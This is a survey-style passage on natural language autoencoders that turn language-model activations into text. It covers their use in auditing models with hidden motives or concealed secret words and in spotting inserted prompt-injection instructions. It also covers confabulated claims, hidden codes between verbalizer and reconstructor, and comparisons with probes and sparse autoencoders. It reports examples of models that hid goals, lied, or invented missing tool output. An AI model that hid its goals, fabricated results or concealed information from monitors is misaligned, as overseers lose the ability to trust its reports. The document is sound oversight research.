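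The NLA helped agents that could search all the training data, because they tended to search only the later training stages. Agents that could search only the early data, which contained the invented documents, usually found them almost at once, and the NLA gave them no advantage. The NLA also didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd habits.

A success rate of 12% to 15% is still low. At 13% per run, ten independent runs would include at least one success 75% of the time, but the auditor would have to recognise the correct report. The test also benefited from earlier research, which had located information about the biases just before the middle of the network. An NLA for a layer two thirds of the way through produced text that mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

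### Using an NLA on fine-tuned models

Training a new NLA for every modified version of a model would be expensive. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an existing NLA still works after the model is fine-tuned. The study used the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models, and 20 Taboo versions of each model with different secret words. The table shows the average change in FVE from the original model, for ordinary prompts and for prompts about the game. The last column shows how far fine-tuning moved the activations for prompts about the game, where 1 is the typical spread between ordinary prompts.

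| Model | Change in FVE, ordinary prompts | Change in FVE, Taboo prompts | Shift, Taboo prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.09 | +0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.05 | −0.02 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.08 | −0.31 | 0.72 |

Light fine-tuning did little harm except with Llama. The increases in FVE don't prove that the descriptions improved. Blasi Núñez and colleagues divide every error by the original model's variance, so the FVE also rises if fine-tuning makes activations easier to predict. Heavier training can make an NLA useless, as it did for a version of Qwen trained on over five trillion additional tokens, mostly code.

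The Taboo models also provide a test of whether a verbalizer only reconstructs the text. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave identical prompts to versions of a model with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The prompts contained none of these words. Explanations named a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of prompt positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the prompts were identical, the difference must come from the activations.

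### Describing the difference between two activations

To learn what fine-tuning has changed, a researcher can subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and have the verbalizer describe the result. The verbalizer was never trained on such differences, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested it on word arithmetic within one model. If activations behave like simple word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give something close to "queen". At the word's own position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and they almost never named the subtracted one. The rate was nearly as high (77% to 82%) when the description of "woman" alone would never have mentioned "queen".

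When given differences between models, the verbalizer recovered the secret word for most Taboo models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so this worked without any prompt about the secret. A few of the successes are weak evidence because the descriptions mentioned "book" for every model, including the one whose secret word was "book". For words not used in training, further reinforcement learning on differences raised the share of descriptions that named the secret from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

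Broader changes were harder to identify. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took three models fine-tuned to give harmful advice on money, health or sport, and asked an agent to work out what the fine-tuning had done. On a scale from 1 to 5, the agent's reports averaged 1.80 when it could only question the models, 2.67 with an NLA, 3.18 with an Activation Oracle, and 3.55 with a training-free method that combines several ways of reading differences. The NLA's descriptions mostly began with a text's genre and format and mentioned its subject in passing, so the agent tended to overlook the subject.

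### Choosing what to read

Each explanation takes over a hundred tokens, so generating one for every position in a long conversation is impractical. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations to find out which positions are worth reading. In conversations where an attacker had inserted instructions into a document, explanations mentioned the attack 13 to 66 times more often at positions in the inserted text than elsewhere.

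One study compared 13 signals from the model's computation, such as its uncertainty about the next token, with a simple ranking of tokens by their place in the conversation. The simple ranking did better in 12 of 14 comparisons. On three of four datasets, reading the explanations at the top 5% of positions found the threat 96% to 100% as often as reading all of them. On the fourth, which contained conversations in which the model lied, it found the threat 81% as often. Random positions did as well on one of the first three datasets, where most explanations mentioned the threat, but reached only 76% and 59% on the other two. The ranking was learned from labelled explanations of similar conversations, which an auditor looking for a new kind of threat would not have.

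Averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens also saves work. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging makes a secret word harder to recover, because the word shows up mainly at one position, but that it helps detect made-up results. In their test, a broken tool prevented Qwen3-8B from completing a task, and the model invented the missing information. Explanations at any point in the invented passage were about equally likely to describe it as fake, so averaging helped until the window became longer than the passage.

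They also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, which helped it find secret words that are easier to read in earlier layers. This might make choosing a layer less of a problem in an audit. But the reconstructor still rebuilt only one layer, so training rewards the verbalizer for describing information in the other layers only if that information helps rebuild the one layer.

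Results on all the tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less informative about how the model solved mathematics problems and about when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for rebuilding an activation may crowd out details useful to an auditor.

One of their experiments compared what a prompt contains with what a model infers from it. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. The model was more accurate when given explanations of its activations than when given the text, for nearly all of the 32 ways they asked. The explanations therefore contained conclusions that the model could not report from the text. But Claude, which is much better at two of these tasks, wrote the summaries for the verbalizer's warm start,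 so the verbalizer may have learned to draw some of these conclusions itself.

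## Whether text explanations of activations are true

Training rewards an NLA for text that lets the reconstructor recover the activation, and the text doesn't have to be true to do that. If the verbalizer described every recipe as a poem and every poem as a recipe, the reconstructor, which trains alongside it, would learn to swap the labels back. The score would not drop, but a human reader would be misled every time. Real NLAs are not this bad, but they make many claims that the source text doesn't support, which researchers call confabulations.

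### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction can't show that an explanation is true. They imagine an NLA describing an activation as one that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The first half of this description identifies the activation, and the second half explains what it does. Their argument has five steps:

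1. An explanation is faithful only if the role it gives an activation is the role the activation really plays in producing the output.
2. The reconstruction score depends only on the distance between the rebuilt activation and the original.
3. To make this distance small, a text has to pick out the right activation, but it need not describe what the activation does.
4. A clause about the activation's role therefore earns credit only for where it moves the reconstruction, and a false clause that moves it to the same place earns the same credit.
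5. A high score is therefore no evidence that the clause is true. To test the clause, someone has to change the activation and see whether the model behaves as the clause predicts.

In the example, a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class could score as well as the claim about bad news.

The example assumes that "sorry" and "unfortunately" give the reconstructor everything it needs. Real explanations never do, since the FVE stays well below 1, so a true clause about the activation's role might supply some of the missing information. It would help only if the activation reflects that role and the reconstructor has learned to connect the wording with that part of the activation. Training may therefore somewhat favour true accounts of the role, but it doesn't guarantee them.

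The steering experiments seem to count against the argument. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation and steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference, the model chose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice. But they argue that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The original activation could have been a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. They make the same point about signs that a model recognises a test, since an activation that only registers an artificial-looking prompt would have responded in the same way to all of Anthropic's manipulations.

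In the audits, the faulty training examples and the attribution graph confirmed particular claims independently of the reconstruction score. Each such success makes the next explanation more likely to be worth following up. It is hard to tell how much more likely, because the case studies describe leads that proved right without counting those that failed.

Šekrst and Geld object that auditors most need independent checks for real models with hidden goals, where such checks are least available because the right answer isn't known. They suggest a partial remedy that uses the NLA itself. A researcher edits the clause about the activation's role and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score gives the clause no support. If it does, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether it behaves as the clause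 predicts.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations reveal the cause of a mistake. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the right answer, followed by one with the square next to a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to establish whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to tell from an explanation which mistakes the square had caused. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of NLA training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They also cite a study in which NLAs and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information of this kind.

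### Which claims about the text are true

Claims about the input text are easier to check than claims about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations of Opus 4.6's activations into single claims and check each against the text. The text supported 64% of claims about its themes, 28% of claims about named people, places or works, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation named a royal chronicle that the passage doesn't mention.

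They then deleted single claims and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. It rose more for true claims than for false ones, and more for false claims related to the text than for unrelated ones. Both patterns were too noisy to identify individual false claims. Šekrst and Geld read the result as support for their view. If the score measured truth, deleting related and unrelated false claims should raise the error equally. The observed order is what we would expect if the score measures closeness.

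A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs across explanations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found when they generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text. If true claims recur three times as often as false ones, recurrence raises the chance that a claim about a detail is true from 24% to about 49%. Mistakes can recur too, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them all.

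A claim about an activation may be true even if the text doesn't support it. Some explanations mentioned Russian in a conversation held entirely in English. They would fail a check against the text, yet they led the researchers to the faulty training data. The figures therefore measure how well explanations describe the text, and claims about the model's reasoning could be more or less accurate than that.

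In the Claude NLAs, the share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even though true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. The quality of the writing declined over the same period.

### Tests for hidden codes

A system that has to restore its own input may learn to hide information in its output. The best-known case is CycleGAN, which is trained to translate images from one collection into the style of another, such as aerial photographs into street maps, and then restore the originals. A street map lacks most of a photograph's detail, but in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler showed that the network had learned to store the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people can hardly see. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes a later scheme that uses CycleGAN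 to hide information on purpose.

An NLA also converts its explanations back into activations, so its verbalizer could pass information to the reconstructor through word choice or the order of its points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting explanations before giving them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but these changes also remove content. The exact wording therefore seems to carry little hidden information.

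A code made of false statements would pass these tests. If "marbles" always stood for apples, a paraphrase or a French translation would still mention marbles, and the reconstructor would still recover the apples. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such codes in small models trained on artificial stories and market scenes. Each text came from a template with slots, so the true content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false words. One code used a slot whose content the model had not yet processed.

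To show that these words were a private convention, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never received the verbalizer's texts. The reconstruction depended on 53% to 89% of the claims in the coded slots with the original reconstructor, but on only 8% to 23% with the replacement. True claims kept their effect, which they would have lost too if the replacement were merely worse.

Dingeto also tested the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time in its explanations. Only about 2% of 1,517 such changes had a detectable effect on the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing left the reconstruction score largely intact, while masking the content words destroyed it. The score for this NLA apparently depends mostly on the general subject, and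 individual facts can be wrong without lowering it much.

### Starting from false descriptions

NLA explanations get their readable style from the warm start on Claude's summaries. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on how much the explanations depend on these summaries. In it, researchers trained several NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B and changed only what Claude wrote.

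In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed," and the verbalizer learned to add it to every explanation. Reconstruction training removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 rounds, about an eighth of the total. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, 9% of explanations still mentioned the city after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200.

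Training removes sentences that are the same for every activation, because they take up part of an explanation's 150-token limit without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. Training doesn't similarly discourage false statements that vary with the text, because those can help the reconstructor.

To test this, the researchers asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but false. The table compares the resulting NLA with a normal one. A claim counts as plausible if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it true of the text, and partly true claims get partial credit.

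| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. In the normal run, reconstruction improved while the share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds.

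A few true words may account for much of the score. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA whose warm start used only the part about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn, much like the codes in Dingeto's artificial stories.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic's recipe uses. The claims of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 were far more accurate, at least about themes, despite a lower FVE of 0.61. Different judges scored the two, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the results show that a high FVE doesn't mean that an NLA's claims are true, and that their truth depends heavily on the descriptions the NLA first learned from.

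### Useful text with mostly unsupported claims

Lek and colleagues measured the accuracy and the usefulness of explanations separately. One AI judge compared every claim with the source text. Another received only the explanation and answered questions about the text, such as its topic, its tense or whether it mentioned a certain name. They evaluated the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, NLAs they trained themselves with the same recipe, and a new type called Flow-NLA:

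| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: released | Retrained | Flow-NLA | Correct answers: released | Retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.4% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.7% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | – | – | 85.7% | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | – | – | 82.7% | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% | – | 77.5% | 78.4% |

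So for every released NLA, more than three quarters of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, yet the judge answered about four in five questions correctly. In one example, the source text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation offered three different real names, all wrong, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader would still learn that the text reveals someone's real name, and roughly how the surname ends.

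Some questions require more than a general impression of the subject. Lek and colleagues also paired similar texts with opposite answers, such as "Alice lends Bob a book" and "Bob lends Alice a book". Without an explanation, the judge could only guess. With explanations from late in training, the geometric mean of its probability for the right answer ranged from 68% to 82% across the three retrained models. As with the shuffled brain scans, this comparison shows that the output depends on the particular input and not just on its category.

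As the retrained NLAs got better at reconstruction, they produced more unsupported claims and writing defects. The correlation between FVE and an index of these two problems was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. FVE and the index rose over the same training runs, so the correlation doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation. But together with the experiment on false summaries, it suggests that the constant error rate in the Claude NLAs is not typical of smaller models.

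### Why reconstruction can ignore useful information

Part of the problem may be that the reconstructor has to commit to a single activation. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation $H$ that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, that is, to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. The reconstruction $u$ must also have length 1. Its expected squared error, given the explanation $z$, is

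$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|H-u\|^2 \,\big|\, z\big] = 2 - 2\,u\cdot\mathbb{E}[H\,|\,z].$$

Without an explanation, the four directions average to zero, so the average error is 2 for every $u$. An explanation that correctly says the activation is horizontal rules out half the possibilities. But right and left also average to zero, so the average error is still 2. For example, a guess of "right" has an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The verbalizer therefore gets no added reward for an explanation that is true and useful.

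In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. Suppose the activation points right, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each coordinate has moved it to $(0.55, 0.5)$. Given only this noisy point, "right" has a probability of 51% and "up" 44%. The best estimate is near $(0.48, 0.41)$, with a squared error of 0.44. If the explanation describes the activation as horizontal, it rules out "up" and raises the probability of "right" to 95%. The best estimate is then $(0.91, 0)$, with a squared error of 0.008, so this time the explanation receives a reward.

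The full reward adds up such errors over many noise levels:

$$R(h,z) = -\tfrac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\|^2\,d\lambda$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, $x_\lambda$ is the noisy activation, and $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Most of the useful signal comes from moderate noise, because the reconstructor can recover the activation without the explanation when there is almost no noise, and the task becomes ordinary reconstruction again when the noisy activation is almost pure noise.

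Flow-NLAs had a rate of unsupported claims 9 to 17 percentage points lower than NLAs trained in the usual way. They also had fewer writing defects and similar accuracy on questions about the text. They were slightly better at predicting whether Gemma would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, but slightly worse at predicting this for Qwen and Apertus.

Flow-NLA mostly prevents the usual increase in unsupported claims relative to the warm start, but a clear majority of its claims are still unsupported. The four directions explain only part of the result: why the new reward favours informative text. A false statement that narrows down the activation would also earn the reward. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not require claims to be supported.

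Bazzani and Mossing directly rewarded true explanations for the last 50 rounds of training. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the text and with likely continuations, and its score became part of the reward. The explanations' claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and most other tests showed no meaningful loss. But when they applied such a reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. For a list of musical genres, the normal NLA described an independent music blog in Washington, while the supervised NLA described a music listing "involving release or artist context".

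The judge can reward only what it can check against the text. It doesn't score claims about the model's inner state, so this training doesn't directly make them more accurate. More accurate claims about the text could even lead readers to trust the claims about the inner state too much.

### Recovering the prompt or answering from memory

Even a true explanation may reveal nothing about the model beyond its prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with two earlier methods, Patchscopes and the verbalizer trained on LatentQA. Both used activations from Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. The LatentQA verbalizer averaged 64% accuracy and Patchscopes 38%. The same Llama model was also right 64% of the time when given only the text and the question.

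They then trained a model to rebuild the prompt from the activations and had an ordinary Llama model answer from the rebuilt prompt. This two-step method matched or beat the LatentQA verbalizer on four of the six types of question. A verbalizer could also be rebuilding the prompt and answering from it, as Chalnev had suspected for arithmetic.

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games. When only the target had learned about these people, neither method ever gave a correct answer. The methods may be unable to read the target's knowledge, or the activations may contain little of it, since a linear probe trained on a related set of invented people was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The reverse test gave clearer evidence. When only the verbalizer had learned about the people, the LatentQA method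 still named the invented attributes 12% to 45% of the time. Apart from lucky guesses, those answers must have come from the verbalizer's own knowledge, because the target had never learned the attributes.

Activation Oracles have the same weakness. They can rely on text inversion or, as *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* also notes, on their own knowledge. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the same problems, gives the example of an oracle that describes a model as uncertain about modular arithmetic. If the nearby text mentions modular arithmetic, the oracle may have recovered those words and guessed that the model was uncertain.

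NLAs receive no question that could suggest an answer, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some explanations copy sentences from the input. They argue that an explanation can't reproduce the whole input, because explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and some training activations come from longer texts. But copying only the last few words can earn a high reconstruction score. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA that reads twelve neighbouring activations at once. Its explanations contained an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the normal version. A reconstructor given only the last twelve tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for this NLA.

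The best evidence that a verbalizer can read more than the prompt from activations comes from models trained to conceal a secret word. Torrielli and colleagues gave such models identical prompts, and the explanations of each model's activations mostly named the word that model was concealing. Recovering the prompt can't explain this result, because the prompts were the same. The verbalizer's own knowledge can't explain it either, because a verbalizer that ignored the activations would name each word equally often for every model. However, naming a single hidden word is much easier than describing a chain of reasoning.

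The audit of the model with a hidden motive is weaker evidence on this point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained its NLA starting from the audited model, which had already been trained on the invented documents about reward models. The verbalizer could therefore have mentioned the Oxford study because of that earlier training, not because the activations encoded it. The finding can still be useful to an auditor, since the audited model had learned the same information, but it doesn't show whether the model was using that information when the activations were recorded. One could test this by giving the same verbalizer activations from a version of the model that was never trained on the documents.

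### Training the target model to be readable

The remedies so far change the verbalizer or its reward. Dingeto proposes changing the target model so that chosen facts are easy to read from its activations. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear predictors to a middle layer during training. The model learns to predict text as usual while helping these predictors recover the chosen content:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{LM}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_\phi\big(h(\theta),\,y\big)$$

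Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\phi$ the predictors' weights, $h$ the activation, $y$ the facts to be recovered, and $w$ the importance of recovering them. The facts come from the training text, so there is no verbalizer and no private code can develop between two models. Dingeto measures success with new probes trained afterwards, to make sure that the predictors and the model haven't adapted to each other.

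In the artificial stories, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. The model's text prediction worsened by only 0.001 nats. The results were more mixed for Pythia-160M, a small real language model. Probes could reliably recover which of 64 chosen words had occurred in the recent text, but only 44% of the words that a new verbalizer named had occurred there, compared with 6% for a model without the extra training.

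Dingeto therefore recommends using the verbalizer to propose claims and a probe to check them. For a randomly chosen true claim and false claim, the probe scored the true one higher 96% of the time with the extra RECAP training, compared with 82% without it. RECAP's advantage was greater when an adversary replaced a true word in an explanation with a false one chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. Choosing the word this way removed about 87% of the score's usual penalty for such a replacement. The probe still ranked true claims above these false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but only 51% of the time, no better than chance, without it.

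The method protects only content that someone has chosen in advance, and an auditor looking for an unknown motive wouldn't know which facts to choose. For words that no one had chosen, the probe did no better than in an ordinary model. Developers can't add the method to a finished model without training it further, and if training continues without the predictors, the benefit fades within a few hundred steps. The largest model tested has 160 million weights. Even for the chosen facts, a correct reading shows only that the activation contains them, not that they affect the model's behaviour. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held this content, the behaviour barely changed.

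## Comparison with probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

Dingeto recommends using a verbalizer to propose claims and a probe to check them, which makes sense because the two methods fail in different ways. A verbalizer can produce claims about any subject, but some of the details are made up. A probe tests only the property it was trained to predict.

### How the alternatives work

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects inputs with labels for some property, freezes the encoder, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w^\top z + b$ predicts the property from the representation $z$. High accuracy on new inputs shows that a simple rule can extract the property. But a probe with many weights can also succeed by memorising. To measure this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for language models in 2019, in which every word gets a fixed random label, so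 a probe can succeed only by memorising which label belongs to which word. When a probe reaches 95% on the real property, memorisation could explain most of its success if it also reaches 90% on the random labels, but is an unlikely explanation if it reaches only 55% on them.

The nearest-neighbour method needs no labels. A program encodes a large collection of photographs and shows the ones whose representations are closest to that of a chosen photograph. If the neighbours of a red car are all red cars, the representation probably contains information about colour. But if every red car in the collection is also a sports car, we can't tell from the neighbours whether colour or body type made their representations close.

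Similarity measures compare two encoders on the same inputs. A common one, linear centred kernel alignment, puts the representations into matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and an average of zero in each column, and computes

$$\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of representations differ only by a rotation and an overall scale. It depends mostly on the directions in which representations vary most, so two encoders can score close to 1 even if only one of them retains a small detail.

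A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation $h$ from a few directions in a large dictionary:

$$a = [Vh + c]_+, \qquad \hat h = Wa + b, \qquad \min\; \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The columns of $W$ are the dictionary's directions, each of length 1, and $a$ contains their strengths. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps most strengths at zero. A person or a language model then labels each direction based on the inputs that activate it most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that dictionaries have unpredictable gaps and that labelling is sometimes difficult.

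An attribution map estimates how much each pixel influenced an answer, for example from the gradient of the classifier's score. It shows where the influential pixels are but not which of their properties mattered. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and others showed that replacing a network's weights with random ones barely changes some popular maps. An attribution graph applies the same idea inside a language model, using gradients to estimate how strongly dictionary features affect an output. It can't include features missing from the dictionary.

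In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies some activations from one run into the other and then runs the remaining layers. If the answer changes, this is direct evidence that those activations matter, but an unchanged answer is weaker evidence that they don't, because another part of the network may supply the same information. The researcher also needs a hypothesis beforehand to choose a suitable pair of inputs.

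| Method | Question it answers | Labels needed | Can reveal something nobody looked for | Causal evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded images | Which inputs fit this representation? | No | Yes | No | Filled-in detail |
| NLA explanations | What might this activation be about? | No, but example summaries | Yes | Only with steering | Confabulation |
| Linear probe | Can a simple rule extract this property? | Yes | No | No | Success through a correlated property |
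| Nearest neighbours | Which inputs have similar representations? | No | Yes, within the collection | No | Several properties in common |
| Similarity measures | Do two encoders arrange inputs alike? | No | No | No | Missed small differences |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which recurring directions make up this activation? | Only to name them | Yes, if the dictionary covers it | Only with steering | Missing or mislabelled directions |
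| Attribution maps and graphs | Which pixels or features influenced this answer? | No | Sometimes | An estimate | Right place, unclear property |
| Activation patching | Do these activations affect this answer? | No, but matched inputs | Rarely | Yes | Another route for the same information |

### The colour of a car

Suppose a classifier distinguishes taxis from other cars. Half of its photographs show taxis. Of the taxis, 90% are yellow, compared with 10% of the other cars. We want to know whether the encoder retains a car's colour and whether the classifier uses it. The encoder might represent only the sign on a taxi's roof. It might also represent colour, which the classifier could either ignore or use. In an idealised case, three methods would give these results:

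| Test | Only the sign represented | Colour represented but unused | Colour represented and used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for "yellow", ordinary photographs | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe for "yellow", randomly recoloured cars | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Images decoded from a taxi painted blue | Mostly yellow taxis | Blue taxis | Blue taxis |
| Taxi score after patching in another colour | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed |

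On ordinary photographs, the probe is right 90% of the time even if the encoder discards colour, because it can predict "yellow" for every taxi. Randomly recolouring the cars exposes this problem, but a control task would not, since the probe hasn't memorised anything. The decoder's output agrees with the probe's on recoloured cars, and it could also show that the encoder lost unlabelled details, such as the number plate. Neither method shows whether the classifier uses the colour.

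To test that by patching, a researcher could encode many cars in both yellow and blue, take the average difference between the two representations and scale it to length 1. Call this direction $v$. For one taxi with representations $z_y$ (yellow) and $z_b$ (blue), the patched representation is

$$z' = z_y + \big(v^\top (z_b - z_y)\big)\,v .$$

If the taxi score is 2.0 for the yellow version, 0.5 for the blue one and 0.8 for $z'$, this direction accounts for $(2.0-0.8)/(2.0-0.5) = 80\%$ of the effect of repainting. Blue paint is usually darker than yellow, so $v$ may partly represent brightness, and the researcher should repeat the test with colours of equal brightness. Copying the whole representation would add no information, because the later layers would then compute the same outputs as for the blue photograph. Running the classifier on repainted cars, as with a counterfactual image, already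 shows whether it responds to the paint, and patching also shows where in the network this happens.

A heatmap would be less useful here, because it could highlight the bodywork whether the classifier relied on its colour or its shape. The answer for a car could also depend on the layer. In the images decoded by Bordes and colleagues, backbones retained background colours that projectors had mostly lost.

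### Sparse autoencoders as reconstruction models

Sparse autoencoders also learn by reconstruction, but they reconstruct activations rather than inputs, so they can't reveal what an encoder has discarded. If the encoder drops a car's colour, a sparse autoencoder can still reconstruct the activations perfectly, but comparing the original photograph with a decoded one could reveal the loss.

Sparse autoencoders also share image decoders' reliance on squared error, which gives the most weight to whatever varies most. A dictionary that leaves out a direction with 0.1% of the variance can still explain 99.9% of it, even if that direction determines the model's answer. Small differences can change a model's answer, as when CLIP labelled an apple an iPod.

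A low reconstruction error also doesn't prove that the dictionary separates properties correctly. Suppose the perpendicular directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ represent "red" and "sports car", and both always occur together with strength 1. Representing them separately gives a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single direction $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$ with strength $\sqrt2$ reconstructs the same activation exactly, with a penalty of only about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favors one entry for red sports cars, much as the β-VAE learned one coordinate for each linked pair of arms.

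Sparse autoencoders can also miss concepts that are rare in their training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite an earlier audit of the model with the hidden motive, in which agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed when the autoencoder's training data lacked the invented documents about reward models. In their own audit, a sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of a reward model's bias. The NLA, which started from the audited model's weights, revealed that idea.

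Sparse autoencoders leave less room for invention than an NLA, because each feature's strength is a simple calculation from the activation. But reconstruction training doesn't use the feature's label, so a wrong label doesn't affect the reconstruction score.

### Studies that applied two methods to the same model

For most of the four self-supervised methods that Bordes and colleagues studied, linear probes and decoded images both indicate that the projector retains less information than the backbone. In Barlow Twins, the projector trailed the backbone on the probe test by about as much as in the other methods (8 to 10 percentage points), but the images decoded from the two were similar. These results are compatible because a linear probe can use only linearly encoded information, while a diffusion decoder can also use information encoded in more complicated ways. The images may also hide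 differences that matter for telling similar categories apart.

In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) fitted decoders and small two-layer probes to the same frozen representations. Their world model has up to four levels, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below. In one simulated environment, a red dot moves through four rooms while a blue dot wanders about and occasionally jumps to a random place. At higher levels, the probes could still recover the red dot's position but not the blue one's, and the blue dot faded from the decoded images. This is probably because the blue dot jumps about every 35 time steps. Predictions cover 5 steps at the lowest level and 40 at the fourth, so the fourth level usually can't predict where the blue dot will be.

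The probes strengthen the evidence from the images, because a decoder trained on squared error may omit a small dot even if the representation contains its position. The images also show features that no probe tested, but these need more caution. In another environment, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze, Zhang and colleagues observe that the higher levels retain the robot's position and the maze's layout but lose the pose of its legs. Probes confirm that the position is retained and the pose is lost. The layout in the images could come from the decoder, which can learn the walls of a fixed maze from its training images.

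They also tested whether the choice of level affects planning. They kept the lowest level's predictions and changed only the representation in which the planner measures the distance to the goal. In the maze, every model they tested succeeded more often with at least one of the higher levels. In two object-moving tasks, where the higher levels had lost little detail, using them brought no clear benefit. This fits the idea that leg pose interferes with planning when the goal is a place, but the higher levels also arrange positions in the maze differently, which could also explain the improvement.

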